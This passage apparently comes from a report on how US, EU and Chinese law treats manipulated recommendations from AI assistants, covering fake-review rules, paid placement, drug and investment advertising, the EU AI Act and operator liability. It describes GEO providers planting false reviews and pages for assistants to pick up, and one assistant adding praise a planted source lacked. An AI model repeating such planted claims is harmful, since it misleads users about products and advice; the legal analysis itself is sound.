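American and European law already prohibits much of the conduct behind manipulated advice. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices. Leaving out an important fact can be deceptive, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) need not prove that a company intended to mislead. In its guidance, the FTC tells endorsers to disclose payments that would affect how people judge the endorsement. An operator that sold a recommendation and presented it as the assistant's own pick would therefore run a serious legal risk. A false public promise that advertisers do not influence answers could itself be deceptive.

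A separate FTC rule from 2024 bans companies from buying, selling or creating fake consumer reviews, including those written by AI, and from presenting a review site they control as independent. The rule covers many of the pages that GEO providers plant for their clients.

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive similarly bans businesses from hiding the commercial purpose of what they publish, commissioning false reviews or posing as consumers. It also requires services that return search results to disclose when someone has paid for a higher place. The directive predates AI assistants, but a paid place in an assistant's list of recommendations looks much like a paid place in search results.

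The FTC has begun to examine AI companies under its existing powers. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about possible consumer protection violations. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that the FTC was looking for unfair or deceptive practices. The agency reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, so the inquiries are not evidence that either company sold influence over its answers.

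### Drugs, investments and the EU AI Act

American and European law differ most on drug advertising. American companies may advertise prescription drugs to the public if they present the risks as well as the benefits. EU law bans such advertising. Both sets of rules were written for advertisements that people see. If an AI model reads a balanced advertisement and repeats only the benefits, it is unclear whether the drug company has broken the American rule, since the company did not write the answer.

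In finance, legal protection depends partly on whether the advice is personal. American investment advisers must act in their clients' interest and disclose conflicts, but the law exempts publishers that give the same general advice to everyone. An assistant that asks about a user's age, savings and plans is hard to fit into that exemption. Under another American law, anyone an issuer pays to promote a security must disclose the payment. In the EU, a firm needs authorisation to give personal investment recommendations, and an adviser that calls itself independent may not keep commissions from product providers. Regulators have not settled how these duties apply to a general-purpose assistant.

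The EU AI Act bans AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Switching a patient from one suitable heart drug to another would probably not meet the last condition. The Act separately bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or economic situation. Promoting payday loans to someone in financial distress could fall under that ban if it distorts the person's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm.

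These bans apply to people who supply or use AI systems. They may not cover a seller who publishes a false review for someone else's assistant to find. Consumer law is better suited to that case.

### China after March 2026

Luo and Chen report that Chinese regulators responded to the GEO trade through the Cyberspace Administration's 2026 Qinglang ("clear and bright") campaign, part of a series of internet clean-ups. China already had relevant laws before the March broadcast. Its Advertising Law requires advertisements to be recognisable as such, and its Anti-Unfair Competition Law, revised in 2025, bans businesses from organising fake reviews to promote another company. This ban fits GEO providers that write false reviews for clients.

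The trade continued under milder names after the broadcast. No one has published before-and-after measurements of how often Chinese assistants recommend planted products, so it is unclear whether the campaign reduced manipulation or mainly changed how providers describe it.

### Who is answerable for a planted claim?

The person who plants a false claim and the company that paid for it are the most obvious parties to hold responsible, but they may be anonymous, abroad or out of money. An injured user would then seek compensation from the assistant's operator, whose legal liability is much less settled.

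In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for what other people write. A search engine that links to a false page can usually rely on this protection. But an AI assistant writes its own answer and may add praise that its source did not contain, as Claude Opus 4.7 did for an invented screen protector. The more the assistant adds, the harder it is to argue that Section 230 applies.

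Even without that protection, an injured user might lose in court. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an American appeals court held that a publisher was not liable to two people who became seriously ill after relying on its mushroom guide. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that a newspaper was not a defective product because it had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

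The new EU Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under it, a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to an injured person because a third party's action also contributed to the harm. If a court found that an assistant was defective because it was too easy to manipulate, the operator could not reduce its liability by blaming the person who planted the page. But the directive does not treat information itself as a product, so courts will have to decide whether bad advice from an assistant is a software defect or merely wrong information. The directive covers injury and property damage, but not purely financial losses, such as those from a bad investment.

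Businesses that run their own assistants cannot blame the technology as easily. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small Canadian case from 2024, a tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Nobody had planted the false information, so the case does not decide whether a business is liable when someone has. A bank whose assistant repeated a planted claim could argue that it took reasonable care, and its record of testing the assistant against such attacks would then be evidence.
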